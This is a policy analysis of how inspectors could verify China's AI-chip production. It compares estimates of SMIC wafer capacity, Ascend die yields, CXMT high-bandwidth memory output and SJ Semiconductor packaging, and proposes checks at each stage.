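Huawei has spent enough to equip a serious plant. Patel and colleagues put its purchases of chipmaking equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also cited reports that the Huawei plants together could overtake SMIC's production in 2026. In *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, Tom's Hardware doubted in 2025 that Huawei's own plant was good enough to make data-centre chips. Its later article, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, nevertheless reported that two dedicated Huawei plants were being added, that their ownership was unclear, and that they could exceed comparable SMIC lines once fully running.

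An agreement that named only SMIC and Huawei would therefore leave a large gap. It would be safer to require China to declare every building equipped for 7 nm-class work, whoever owns it.

### The conflict over capacity

Estimates of how many advanced wafers China can process differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues modelled SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below as 45,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei cited unnamed sources who said China was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026).

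The bank UBS gave an estimate closer to Nikkei's, that all of China could process 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 22/28 nm and below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. That category includes less advanced lines as well as the 7 nm ones, so SMIC could hardly have had 45,000 at 7 nm alone. Tom's Hardware gave a newer figure for roughly the same category, without naming a source, of 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. Even this newer figure is only about what SemiAnalysis expects from SMIC's 7 nm-class and better lines alone.

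Part of the gap may come from counting different things. Nikkei's sources described output, while SemiAnalysis modelled capacity. Zhao told analysts that SMIC had bought some key machines before it could get the accompanying equipment, and that the machines might not form working lines in 2026. If so, an estimate based on delivered machines would be higher than a count of finished wafers. I don't expect this to explain a difference of 25,000 wafers, though, and nobody outside China has published the line-by-line records that could explain it.

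The forecasts are closer together than the starting points. Nikkei's target of 100,000 by early 2028 is not far above SemiAnalysis's 80,000 for 2027, but it also covers Hua Hong and several Huawei-linked companies, and SMIC could not meet it alone. Zhao expected SMIC to add about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month in 2026 across all its processes, and Tom's Hardware thought much of that would go to older ones. Even if all of it were advanced, SMIC would only go from 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. The rest would have to come from places such as Pengxinwei and Dongguan Guangmao, which are still building pilot lines and whose output outsiders know least about.

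The Chinese government reportedly plans to decide who gets the new wafers. Huawei would receive the most, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, Moore Threads and others, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*, which also draws on Nikkei. If Beijing allocates wafers this way, officials will have a list of how many each designer was promised, and inspectors could ask to compare it with SMIC's figures.

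### Yield and cycle time

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. The figure analysts repeat most is Morgan Stanley's forecast that 30% of SMIC's AI dies would work by the end of 2025. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took it from a fragment of the bank's report posted on social media. In March 2025, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* relayed a claim from unnamed industry sources that SMIC's 5 nm yield was a third of TSMC's. That would put it at 33% at most, but a yield is hard to interpret without the die size.

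The yield formula given earlier, e^(−AD), can adjust for die size. If Morgan Stanley's 30% refers to the 665 mm² dies of the 910 series, it implies about 0.18 fatal defects per square centimetre, and 48% of the 950's 400 mm² dies would work at that rate. Epoch AI's hypothetical yield of 70% on the 137 mm² Kirin 9020 implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre and a yield of 35% on the 950. Both calculations use figures from the older N+2 process, and N+3 may yield less because it has more steps that can go wrong. A yield of 40% is a reasonable working assumption for the 950, but nobody has measured it.

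Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimated that SMIC takes about six months to process a wafer of Ascend dies, and that packaging and module assembly take another two. Tom's Hardware gives 90 to 100 days for TSMC's 7 nm-class wafers, and packaging adds 30 to 60 days, for a total of four to five months. Press reports often compare the eight months for SMIC's chips with three for TSMC's, which is unfair because the TSMC figure excludes packaging.

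Because the production cycle is long, inspectors who track wafer starts would get about eight months' warning of a rise in finished chips. The long cycle also means that, at 2,700 Ascend wafers a month, SMIC would have about 16,000 wafers in production when an agreement took effect, enough for 375,000 chips at the yields assumed here.

Differences in yield and timing can make compatible estimates look contradictory. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend. At 80 die sites a wafer and a 30% yield, that makes about two million 910-series dies a year. JP Morgan expected Huawei to get 600,000 to 650,000 dies of roughly that size from domestic plants. But wafers that SMIC started in the second half of 2025 would not finish until 2026, and 30% was the yield for the end of the year. If half the year's wafers finished in 2025, at an average yield of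 20%, and few were already in production when the year began, 7,000 wafers a month would give about 670,000 dies that year.

### From wafers to chips

Huawei needs few wafers to make the 750,000 950PRs it reportedly plans. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei must assemble 937,500 packages, which use 1.875 million working dies. At a 40% yield, 57 of the 143 dies on each wafer work. SMIC would therefore have to process about 32,800 wafers a year, or 2,700 a month. The table repeats the calculation at lower and higher yields.

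| Die yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafers a month for 750,000 units | Share of a 20,000-wafer capacity | Share of a 60,000-wafer capacity | Units a year from 2,700 wafers a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 29 | 5,500 | 27% | 9% | 370,000 |
| 40% | 57 | 2,700 | 14% | 5% | 740,000 |
| 60% | 86 | 1,800 | 9% | 3% | 1.1 million |

If inspectors counted exactly 2,700 Ascend wafers a month but had no evidence about yield, they could conclude only that Huawei was making between 370,000 and 1.1 million chips a year. Under a cap of 750,000, they could not tell whether China was at half the limit or 50% over it.

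At a 40% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 5.5 million 950s a year. Even Nikkei's low figure for capacity therefore leaves room for far more Ascends than anyone thinks Huawei is making, which supports SemiAnalysis's view that memory is the tighter constraint. (Patel and colleagues go too far when they write that 20,000 wafers could produce millions of Ascend dies per month. That many wafers have room for only 1.6 million of the 910C's dies, working or not. Tom's Hardware gives the estimate as several million chips a year, which is plausible.)

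Other analysts still describe processor capacity as scarce. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) calls China's access to advanced logic manufacturing "severely constrained", and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, treat that access as a more immediate problem than chip design. Capacity is probably scarce because Ascend has to share it with designers such as Cambricon. Cambricon is targeting 500,000 chips for 2026, including up to 300,000 of its Siyuan 590 and 690 processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

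Phone chips probably take more wafers than the 950PR does. A wafer has room for about 450 dies the size of the Kirin 9030, and about 310 of them would work at a 70% yield. If Huawei needed, for illustration, 30 million working dies a year, SMIC would have to process about 8,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues argue that Huawei could cut back on phone chips without hurting China's wider phone industry, because rivals such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still buy theirs from TSMC. SMIC could then move thousands of wafers a month from phone chips to AI chips without adding machines or changing its total wafer output.

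### What inspectors would need to see

Small misstatements about a shared line's output could hide many AI chips. If SMIC declared 8,000 phone wafers a month and a tenth of them actually carried Ascend dies, Huawei would gain about 220,000 chips a year. Inspectors could check for this at several points between the blank wafer and the tested die, and each check has a weakness that another can cover.

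Inspectors would begin with wafer starts by product. Chip plants move 300 mm wafers in sealed carriers, typically 25 at a time, and give each batch, called a lot, a product code that determines how the machines process it. A sealed counter where blank wafers enter the line would give the total, and the codes would divide it between Ascend, Kirin and everything else. The total is fairly hard to fake if every wafer has to pass the counter, and inspectors could compare it with deliveries of blank wafers and with what the plant's lithography machines can process. However, SMIC could hide Ascend production by labeling those lots as phone chips or engineering tests.

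Photomasks are much better evidence of what a wafer carries, because SMIC can't print an Ascend die without Ascend masks. A lithography machine can expose at most about 850 mm² at once, enough for one or two of the 950's compute dies or for four or more phone processors. The mask carries the same arrangement at a larger scale, so an inspector could tell the two apart by the die outlines without studying the circuits. The machines also log which mask they loaded and how many wafers they exposed with it.

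SMIC could cheat by ordering a duplicate set of Ascend masks with the identification codes of a phone chip. Inspectors would therefore also need the mask shops' records and the right to examine masks in use. If they could rule out duplicates, they could easily enforce a halt by sealing a single mask, since a die needs every mask in its set. However, they couldn't use masks to tell a 950PR from a 950DT, because both use the same compute die.

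The plant's tracking software logs each lot at every machine it visits, with the time, the recipe and, for lithography steps, the mask. To pass off an Ascend lot as a phone lot, SMIC would have to invent about six months of consistent history, including exposures with phone masks at times when those masks were free. It could do this because it controls the database and could keep a second version for inspectors. Inspectors could guard against this by picking a wafer carrier from the factory floor, asking for its history on the spot, and comparing the answer with machine logs they had copied and sealed months earlier. They could also run a material balance on the wafers, including those still on the line.

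Inspectors can get the yield from the probe test, which produces a map of each wafer showing which dies passed. The map also identifies the product, since a wafer of Kirin 9030s has about three times as many dies as a wafer of 950s. SMIC could cheat by making the test too strict, recording good dies as failures and using them later. Designers often sell imperfect dies with the faulty sections switched off, so SMIC could also report such dies as scrap while Huawei uses them in a cheaper model. Inspectors would need to retest some of the rejects on equipment they trust.

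Phone chips made on the same line provide another check on yield. If SMIC reported that 70% of its Kirin dies worked but only 20% of its Ascend 950 dies did, the figures would be inconsistent, because the defect rate implied by the Kirin yield predicts a yield of about 35% for the 950. SMIC could understate the Kirin yield to match, but it would need to explain how so few good dies supplied all the phones that Huawei sold. The comparison is approximate because the two designs tolerate defects differently, so a modest gap would not prove cheating.

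Rejected dies deserve as much attention as good ones. At a 40% yield and 2,700 wafers a month, SMIC would reject about 230,000 Ascend dies a month. If 5% of those worked and were diverted, Huawei could make another 56,000 chips a year. Inspectors could count the rejects against the test maps and watch the plant crush them. They would first have to check that a sample of the scrap was what SMIC claimed, because SMIC might try to substitute phone dies, blank silicon or old dies from TSMC.

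Sampling finished wafers is the simplest check, because anyone can see whether a wafer carries large Ascend dies or small phone dies. If a tenth of the declared phone wafers carried Ascend dies, inspectors who examined 22 chosen at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a hundred did, they would need to examine about 230 to have the same chance. These odds hold only if the sample is drawn from every wafer the plant makes, so if SMIC were cheating, it would do better to keep the illicit wafers out of the sampled stock than to rely on inspectors missing them.

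Die size could also stop being a reliable way to identify AI chips. Huawei might split a future Ascend into several phone-sized dies, though this would reduce performance somewhat. It might also have SMIC make its server processors, which Patel and colleagues believe it has been getting from TSMC. SMIC would then be producing large dies that were not AI chips. In either case, inspectors would need to look at the layout of a sampled die. In Ahmad and Wagner's images of the Kirin 9030, the processor cores, graphics unit and caches are easy to tell apart, whereas an AI chip devotes most of its area to repeated blocks of arithmetic circuits. The Kirin has a small AI section too, which Huawei also calls Ascend, so an agreement would have to define an AI chip by how much of this circuitry it contains, not just whether it has any.

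## Counting high-bandwidth memory at CXMT and smaller makers

If SMIC can make more Ascend dies than Huawei can get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for, inspectors might learn more by counting the memory than by counting the dies. Few Chinese plants can make HBM, and a chip designed for it is useless without it. But accounts of Chinese HBM production in 2026 range from samples to enough for hundreds of thousands of chips, and half of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year probably contain no HBM.

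### From memory wafer to finished stack

HBM starts out as DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. CXMT sells ordinary DRAM in two families, DDR for PCs and servers and LPDDR mainly for phones, and it can make HBM dies with the same process. Its HBM3 uses a die from the 16 nm-class process it calls G4, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expected most of the company's DRAM in 2026 to come from G4 too, so a count of G4 wafers would reveal little about HBM. (HBM3 is one generation behind HBM3E and two behind HBM4, the newest type on sale.)

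The process for making high-bandwidth memory first differs from that for most ordinary memory when machines etch deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fill them with copper. These vertical connections carry signals straight through one die to the next. Workers then glue the wafer to a carrier, grind it down to about 50 micrometres, half the thickness of a sheet of paper, and cut it into dies. A separate wafer supplies the base dies, which route signals in and out of each stack.

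A bonding machine stacks eight or twelve memory dies on each base die. In the method that ZDNet Korea attributes to CXMT, heat tacks each die in place, a second heating melts all the solder joints at once, and a liquid resin fills the gaps. A tester then checks the whole stack. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria 2025) treats the memory dies, the base die and the packaging as three separate obstacles for CXMT, because each can hold CXMT back at a different generation of HBM.

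Copper-filled holes and base dies are the clearest signs of HBM. Thinning is weaker evidence, since manufacturers also thin the dies in phone memory. Some high-capacity server modules also have copper-filled holes, so an inspector who found them would still need to look for base dies.

Import records for the machines are less useful. Epoch AI lists US export controls on the tools that fill the holes and on some that etch them, but none on bonders. So CXMT can buy much of a stacking line without anyone applying for a US licence. Tom's Hardware reports in *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* that Naura and other Chinese companies are developing their own stacking tools.

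### The dispute over output

CXMT's public documents contain almost nothing about HBM. In its December 2025 reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, CXMT (长鑫科技, 2025) described its DRAM products as the DDR and LPDDR series. According to Wang and colleagues, its listing prospectus includes no HBM project and never mentions HBM, and DDR and LPDDR brought in roughly 99% of its 2025 revenue. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reported that CXMT presented two new phone-memory chips when it announced mass production of its next DRAM process in September 2026.

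That omission is weak evidence. CXMT's revenue in 2025 was about $8.6 billion, so the remaining 1% would be $86 million. At $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch assumes for smuggled HBM, that would buy about 240,000 stacks of 24 GB each. CXMT also planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan on the listed projects, less than half of the 66.6 billion it raised in its July listing, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

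Supply-chain reports conflict on when CXMT will mass-produce HBM3. DIGITIMES reported in October 2025 that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners. In April 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that CXMT was still ordering only enough HBM3 materials and parts to make samples, and quoted an industry source who doubted that mass production would start that year. A month later, the Korean outlet ETNews reported that CXMT would start mass-producing eight-layer HBM3 in 2026 and convert about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM, according to Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*. The April report deserves more weight because it rests on purchases, which CXMT has to make before it can mass-produce HBM3.

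The Information reported in September that CXMT had begun risk production of HBM3E, an early run before customers have fully qualified the product. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were evaluating it, with commercial use possible in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. In late October, two unnamed sources put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) concluded on 25 November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

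The models give higher estimates. Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. They forecast 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch's estimate of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 is based on the same wafer figures.

Huawei sells the 950DT with a memory it calls HiZQ 2.0. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, Huawei says it designed the memory in-house but has given few production details. Downing notes that Huawei is shipping HBM without naming a source.

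### What could reconcile the accounts

Timing explains some of the conflict. The figure of 30,000 wafers a month is a forecast for the end of 2026, so CXMT could reach that rate in December and still have delivered few stacks.

"In volume" is also a relative term. In Epoch's model, Nvidia gets 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, so a supply large enough for 240,000 chips would still look tiny beside the South Korean companies' output. People have used "mass production" just as loosely. An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, reported that mass production had begun, but Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT hadn't shipped much HBM and lacked the tools to convert its ordinary production lines.

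The reports may also describe different products. T-Head and Cambricon are testing standard HBM3E, whereas Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to have a custom HBM that doesn't follow the industry standard. CXMT could sell memory wafers or dies to Huawei, let another company stack them, and truthfully record the sale as DRAM. A reporter who asked about CXMT's HBM would then hear only about the HBM3E samples.

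The 950DT's speed is consistent with a custom memory design. Huawei advertises 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth from four stacks, or 1 TB/s each. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, which delivers about 0.8 TB/s a stack. Four such stacks would reach only 3.3 TB/s, so Huawei must be using a wider or faster custom interface, buying better memory abroad, or advertising more bandwidth than the chip delivers. Taking apart several 950DTs from different months would narrow down these explanations, since markings on the dies usually identify the manufacturer.

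SemiAnalysis's forecast may be too high, since it dates from June, before the reports that CXMT's HBM3E was still in trial runs. The most likely explanation is that CXMT supplies some HBM3-class memory to Huawei while its standard product lags, but no public record shows a Chinese-made stack inside a 950DT.

### DeepSeek's order as a test

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. Those chips would contain at least 640,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, using Epoch's figure of four per chip. If 20% of packages fail and their memory is lost, Huawei would need at least 800,000 stacks.

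SemiAnalysis's yields give a rough idea of how many wafers that takes. Wang and colleagues model 35% of CXMT's HBM dies as good and 70% of stacks as surviving assembly. Assuming each die covers 120 mm², a wafer holds 528. About 185 would work, enough for 23 eight-layer stacks, of which 16 would survive assembly. Working backwards from Epoch's 240,000 chips also gives about 16 stacks a wafer. DeepSeek's order would therefore take about 50,000 wafers. The 144 GB version of the chip uses twelve-layer stacks and would take at least 75,000.

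To finish the chips in 2026, CXMT had to start those wafers by about the end of July. If its HBM starts rose evenly through the year from 5,000 wafers a month towards 30,000, it would have started about 86,000 by then. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, which would be 64,500 of the 86,000 wafers. On SemiAnalysis's path, CXMT could just about fill DeepSeek's order, but doing so would use more than three-quarters of Huawei's share.

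The same order could not be filled in 2026 if CXMT were still making only samples. Epoch's scenario has enough smuggled memory for only 80,000 950DTs, so smuggling would not make up the difference unless Epoch has badly underestimated it. If DeepSeek has 160,000 of the chips running early in 2027, somebody in China was probably making HBM in quantity by mid-2026.

However, DeepSeek has given no delivery dates, and the planned chips may not all arrive. If they arrive over the course of 2027, CXMT would have time to make the memory even on the sceptical account, since it would need ten months at 5,000 wafers a month. Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight component supply, which suggests that it can't fill its orders quickly. It has not said which component is short.

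### How fast the capacity is growing

CXMT has grown faster than analysts expected. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that it would process 490,000 wafers a month in 2030. By June 2026, Wang and colleagues expected 500,000 by the end of 2028, and Morgan Stanley has since published the same figure for 2028, according to The Korea Times. The table shows SemiAnalysis's forecasts for HBM and for all of CXMT's DRAM. The last column shows how many 96 GB 950DTs a full year of production at each rate would supply, assuming 16 stacks per wafer and 80% of packages working.

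| End of year | HBM wafer starts a month | Total wafers a month | HBM share | 950DTs a year at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 (estimate) | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% | 190,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% | 1.2 million |
| 2027 (forecast) | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% | 2.1 million |
| 2028 (forecast) | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% | 3.8 million |

These numbers cover every customer, and Epoch expects Huawei's share to fall to 65% by 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for memory. They are also based on a constant yield, which is a cautious assumption. At SK Hynix's 70% yield, a wafer would give about 46 stacks, and CXMT could nearly triple its HBM output from the same number of wafers.

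At the 20% conversion ETNews reported, CXMT's expected capacity at the end of 2026 would yield about 70,000 HBM wafers a month, more than twice SemiAnalysis's figure. OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'* also cites 20%, but as a plan for 2026. SemiAnalysis doesn't expect CXMT to reach that share until 2028. The plan may be real but behind schedule, since ZDNet Korea also described repeated delays.

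CXMT has a commercial reason to move slowly into HBM. Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM, and that those bits are more profitable at 2026 prices. They expect CXMT to move into HBM anyway because the government wants AI chips. The United States could therefore learn something about Beijing's priorities, as well as its capacity, from a jump in HBM's share of wafer starts.

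Revenue is a poor substitute for a count. CXMT's third-quarter revenue in 2026 was more than seven times the year before, but much of the increase came from higher prices. Wang and colleagues found that in the first quarter the company shipped only 11% more bits than in the previous quarter, while its average price rose 57%. Filings are not much better. CXMT told the exchange that it had used about 95% of its capacity in the first half of 2025. In a table showing how its profits depend on shipments, it varied the monthly volume by up to 30,000 wafers without stating the starting volume.

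The high utilisation would help inspectors, though, because a plant that is already nearly full can't add HBM wafers unless it installs machines or makes less DDR and LPDDR. Outsiders can see new buildings going up, which takes years, but they can't see conversion inside an existing plant, which is quicker.

### Smaller makers

Counting HBM only at CXMT would already miss some Chinese production. Epoch assumes that XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sends all of it to Huawei. On that assumption, XMC supplies the memory for nearly 30,000 of the 240,000 950DTs, but its actual output is unknown.

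JHICC, in Fujian province, and SwaySure, in Shenzhen, matter more for the end of the decade. Epoch expects both to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. It cites estimates that China as a whole could by then start 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, nearly three times what CXMT alone is expected to reach in 2028. If SwaySure owns the disputed Guanlan plant, inspectors looking for an undeclared processor line there would also need authority to check for memory production.

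Downing's survey includes plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. An agreement would have to specify whether foreign-owned plants count as domestic production. It would also have to cover companies that stack DRAM but don't make it. YMTC, China's main maker of storage chips, already bonds whole wafers together for its own products, so stacking skills are not confined to DRAM makers.

### Checks inside the memory plants

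Inspectors would want CXMT's wafer starts broken down by memory design. The methods described for SMIC would work here too, and inspectors could recognise an HBM die by the region reserved for vertical connections, which ordinary DRAM lacks. But CXMT is so large that misreporting even a small share of its wafers could hide a lot of HBM. One per cent of 350,000 wafers a month is 3,500, enough memory for about 134,000 950DTs a year. A random sample of 230 wafers, as at SMIC, would give inspectors a 90% chance of detecting misreporting on that scale. They would have to examine about 800 to have the same chance of detecting 1,000 hidden wafers a month, which would supply 38,000 chips a year.

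Inspectors would do better to monitor the machines that etch and fill the holes, because every HBM memory wafer has to pass through them and most of CXMT's other wafers do not. They could seal a counter to each machine and ignore the rest of the plant. However, CXMT does not have to own all of the machines. Patel and colleagues reported that the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu were building capacity for both the vertical connections and the stacking. Inspectors would therefore need to know where every whole wafer goes when it leaves a memory plant.

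Two packaging and test companies, Peyton and Xinfeng, are next door to CXMT's Hefei plant or across the street from it, and Xinfeng gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT, according to Wang and colleagues. CXMT was also setting up HBM packaging subsidiaries in Shanghai in 2025. This doesn't prove that Peyton or Xinfeng stacks HBM, but it does mean that a declaration covering only CXMT's own buildings could leave out the stacking lines.

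At the stacking line, inspectors should count base dies. Each stack has exactly one, whether it has eight layers or twelve, so the number of base dies used gives the number of stacks attempted. If another company makes the base dies, its shipments would give inspectors a count that CXMT doesn't control. The bonding machines also log each placement. At 30,000 wafers a month and the yields assumed here, they would place about 5.5 million memory dies a month, which would be hard to pass off as development work.

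The test records show how many stacks work. Without them, even a perfect wafer count leaves a wide range of possible output. At 30,000 wafers a month, an overall yield of 20% would give about 4.8 million working stacks a year, and a yield of 30% would give about 7.1 million. As at SMIC, inspectors would have to retest some of the rejects.

Rejected memory dies are a bigger problem because there are so many of them. At a 35% yield, CXMT would discard about 10 million HBM dies a month. If 2% of those were good and went to an undeclared stacking line, they would provide enough memory for about 43,000 950DTs a year. A material balance of individual dies would not be accurate enough to rule this out, so inspectors would have to watch the plant crush the rejects.

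Shipment records would have to name the final buyer of each HBM stack and the plant that received it, so that inspectors could compare CXMT's shipments with that plant's receipts. CXMT's reply to the exchange identifies several customers only by letter, such as Customer C. Distributors accounted for 73% of its main business revenue in the first half of 2025, and inspectors couldn't tell from a distributor's name who ends up with the memory. Standard HBM stacks carry a serial number that a tester can read electronically, which would let inspectors trace individual stacks from the test floor to a finished chip. Negotiators would have to require that Huawei's custom memory carry such a number too.

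### Whether memory alone would be enough

Monitoring HBM at a handful of companies would cover all of China's AI chip designers at once. The number of stacks is also a fair guide to computing power, at least for today's Ascend chips. A million stacks would be enough for 125,000 910Cs, which use eight each, or 250,000 950DTs, which use four. But the 910C is faster, so the difference in computing power is smaller, with roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents from the 910Cs and 125,000 from the 950DTs.

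The main objection concerns the 950PR, whose memory Epoch believes resembles LPDDR. The published specifications support that. The chip has 128 GB of memory but only 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, and LPDDR would provide that combination of large capacity and low bandwidth. Reaching 128 GB with HBM3E would take four stacks, since each holds at most 36 GB, and four stacks could deliver up to 4.9 TB/s.

Other accounts differ from Epoch's. OhmyNews describes the 950PR's memory, which Huawei calls HiBL 1.0, as Huawei's own HBM, while Tom's Hardware treats both memories in the 950 series as proprietary types distinct from HBM3. Epoch acknowledges that CXMT may have designed a hybrid for Huawei. If HiBL is a slow kind of stacked memory, the treaty's wording would determine whether inspectors counted it. A safer definition of the controlled item would be any memory mounted in the same package as an AI processor,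 whatever its brand or speed.

Even with that definition, inspectors couldn't count the 950PR's memory at CXMT if it is LPDDR. The 750,000 chips that Huawei reportedly plans for 2026 would need 96 million gigabytes. If an LPDDR wafer holds three times the bits of an HBM wafer, CXMT could make that from about 7,000 wafers a month, or 2% of the capacity it is expected to have at the end of the year. The rest of its LPDDR goes into phones and other devices, and the dies may be identical. Inspectors at the memory plant couldn't tell which dies Huawei will put beside a processor.

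A limit on HBM alone would also push Huawei towards the 950PR. Both versions of the 950 use the same compute dies, so if HBM production stopped, Huawei could package the dies with LPDDR and make just as many chips. China's output in H100-equivalents would stay the same, but the chips would be less useful in practice. A language model first processes the user's prompt, which mostly takes arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, which requires fetching the whole model from memory repeatedly. The 950PR is well suited to processing prompts but generates answers slowly. DeepSeek chose the 950DT for its data centre, which suggests that the difference matters to buyers.

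How long HBM will matter is less certain. Huawei's published roadmap through 2029 shows no plan to use LPDDR in later Ascends, but Epoch points out that a severe enough shortage could change that, and that new software techniques could reduce the need for bandwidth. Huawei could also put less HBM on each chip, so that the same number of stacks would support more computing power.

HBM records would be most useful alongside a count of compute dies at SMIC. Suppose SMIC shipped enough good Ascend 950 dies for a million chips and the memory makers shipped enough stacks for 400,000. China would have to account for the other 600,000 pairs of dies as 950PRs, chips with imported memory, losses in packaging, or dies still in storage. Inspectors who counted only the stacks would not know that those dies existed.

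## Counting finished chips at packaging and test plants

The packaging plant is the place to find out what happened to those dies. Compute dies and memory arrive there separately and leave as finished units, which are what a cap on chips would most naturally limit. Inspectors who count them there don't have to estimate how many dies SMIC threw away or how many memory stacks CXMT spoiled. They would also catch chips built around foreign parts. But more companies can package a chip than can make its dies, and a plant can hide good units by reporting them as failures.

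### Who packages Ascend

JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian are China's large general packaging companies. SJ Semiconductor is smaller but probably matters more for AI chips that use HBM. It was China's fourth-largest packaging and testing company in 2024, according to Gartner figures in The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026). It also earned about 85% of mainland China's revenue that year from 2.5D packaging, which places dies side by side on an interposer, according to an estimate in its prospectus, summarised in Chen and Li's *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (2025) for the brokerage Huaan Securities. SJ Semiconductor began as a joint venture between SMIC and JCET, and SMIC sold its majority stake in 2021.

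The prospectus refers to SJ Semiconductor's largest customer only as "customer A". This customer's share of revenue rose from 40.56% in 2022 to 74.40% in the first half of 2025, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). Multi-chip packaging, the category that includes 2.5D work, made up 56% of revenue in that half-year. Other customers accounted for only about 26% of revenue, so even if they bought only multi-chip packaging, customer A must have bought more than half of it. Customer A also bought other services, which would fit a company that designs both AI chips and phone processors. The obvious candidate is Huawei, though this is an inference.

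Competitors are moving into the same work. TrendForce reports that JCET is speeding up mass production of its own multi-chip process for AI chips and that Tongfu gained an early lead through its work with the American chip designer AMD, but gives no volumes for either company. Epoch AI says Huawei's roadmap depends on its "back-end manufacturing partners". This suggests that outside companies do most of the packaging, though Huawei could also run its own line.

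### What the filings show

SJ Semiconductor's accounts are the best public record of China's advanced packaging. The table combines Chen and Li's summary with the company's unaudited half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026).

| Period | Multi-chip packaging revenue (yuan) | Share of company revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 86 million | 5% |
| 2023 | 745 million | 25% |
| 2024 | 2.08 billion | 44% |
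| First half of 2025 | 1.78 billion | 56% |
| First half of 2026 | 1.83 billion | 54% |

These revenue figures are hard to convert into chip counts. Customers supply the wafers and pay a processing fee, so the revenue excludes most of a chip's value. At an illustrative fee of 4,000 yuan per package, revenue for the first half of 2026 would correspond to about 460,000 packages. At 8,000 yuan, it would correspond to about 230,000. The category also includes packages for phone and watch processors.

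The trend in revenue from multi-chip packaging is more informative. It grew 24-fold between 2022 and 2024, but by only 2.6% in the year to the first half of 2026. In Epoch's model, Ascend output nearly doubles in 2026. Both figures could be right, because the 950PR, which accounts for half of Epoch's total, may not need an interposer, and the 950DT was not due until the last quarter. SJ Semiconductor also said that "core materials" for multi-chip packaging were in short supply, without saying which. A sharp rise in revenue in the second half of the year would fit the 950DT's schedule. If revenue stays flat, either another company is packaging the chip or Huawei is making fewer than Epoch expects.

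Capacity has been growing faster than revenue. During the half-year, SJ Semiconductor's balance of unfinished construction and uninstalled equipment fell by 36%, mainly because new machines entered service. The larger of the two projects in its prospectus costs 8.4 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and would add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-chip packaging. The other would add 4,000 wafers a month of vertical die stacking. The company broke ground on a further 9.8 billion yuan expansion in Jiangyin in May 2026 and on a 10 billion yuan plant in Shanghai in June.

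Packaging wafers differ from SMIC's because they typically carry interposers. The compute dies and HBM in a 950DT cover about 1,280 mm², if each HBM stack takes up 120 mm². If gaps and smaller dies bring the interposer to 1,700 mm², about 25 would fit on a wafer, and 16,000 wafers would be enough for 400,000 packages. If 80% of those worked, SJ Semiconductor's larger project could package in one month all 320,000 of the 950DTs that Epoch expects for 2026.

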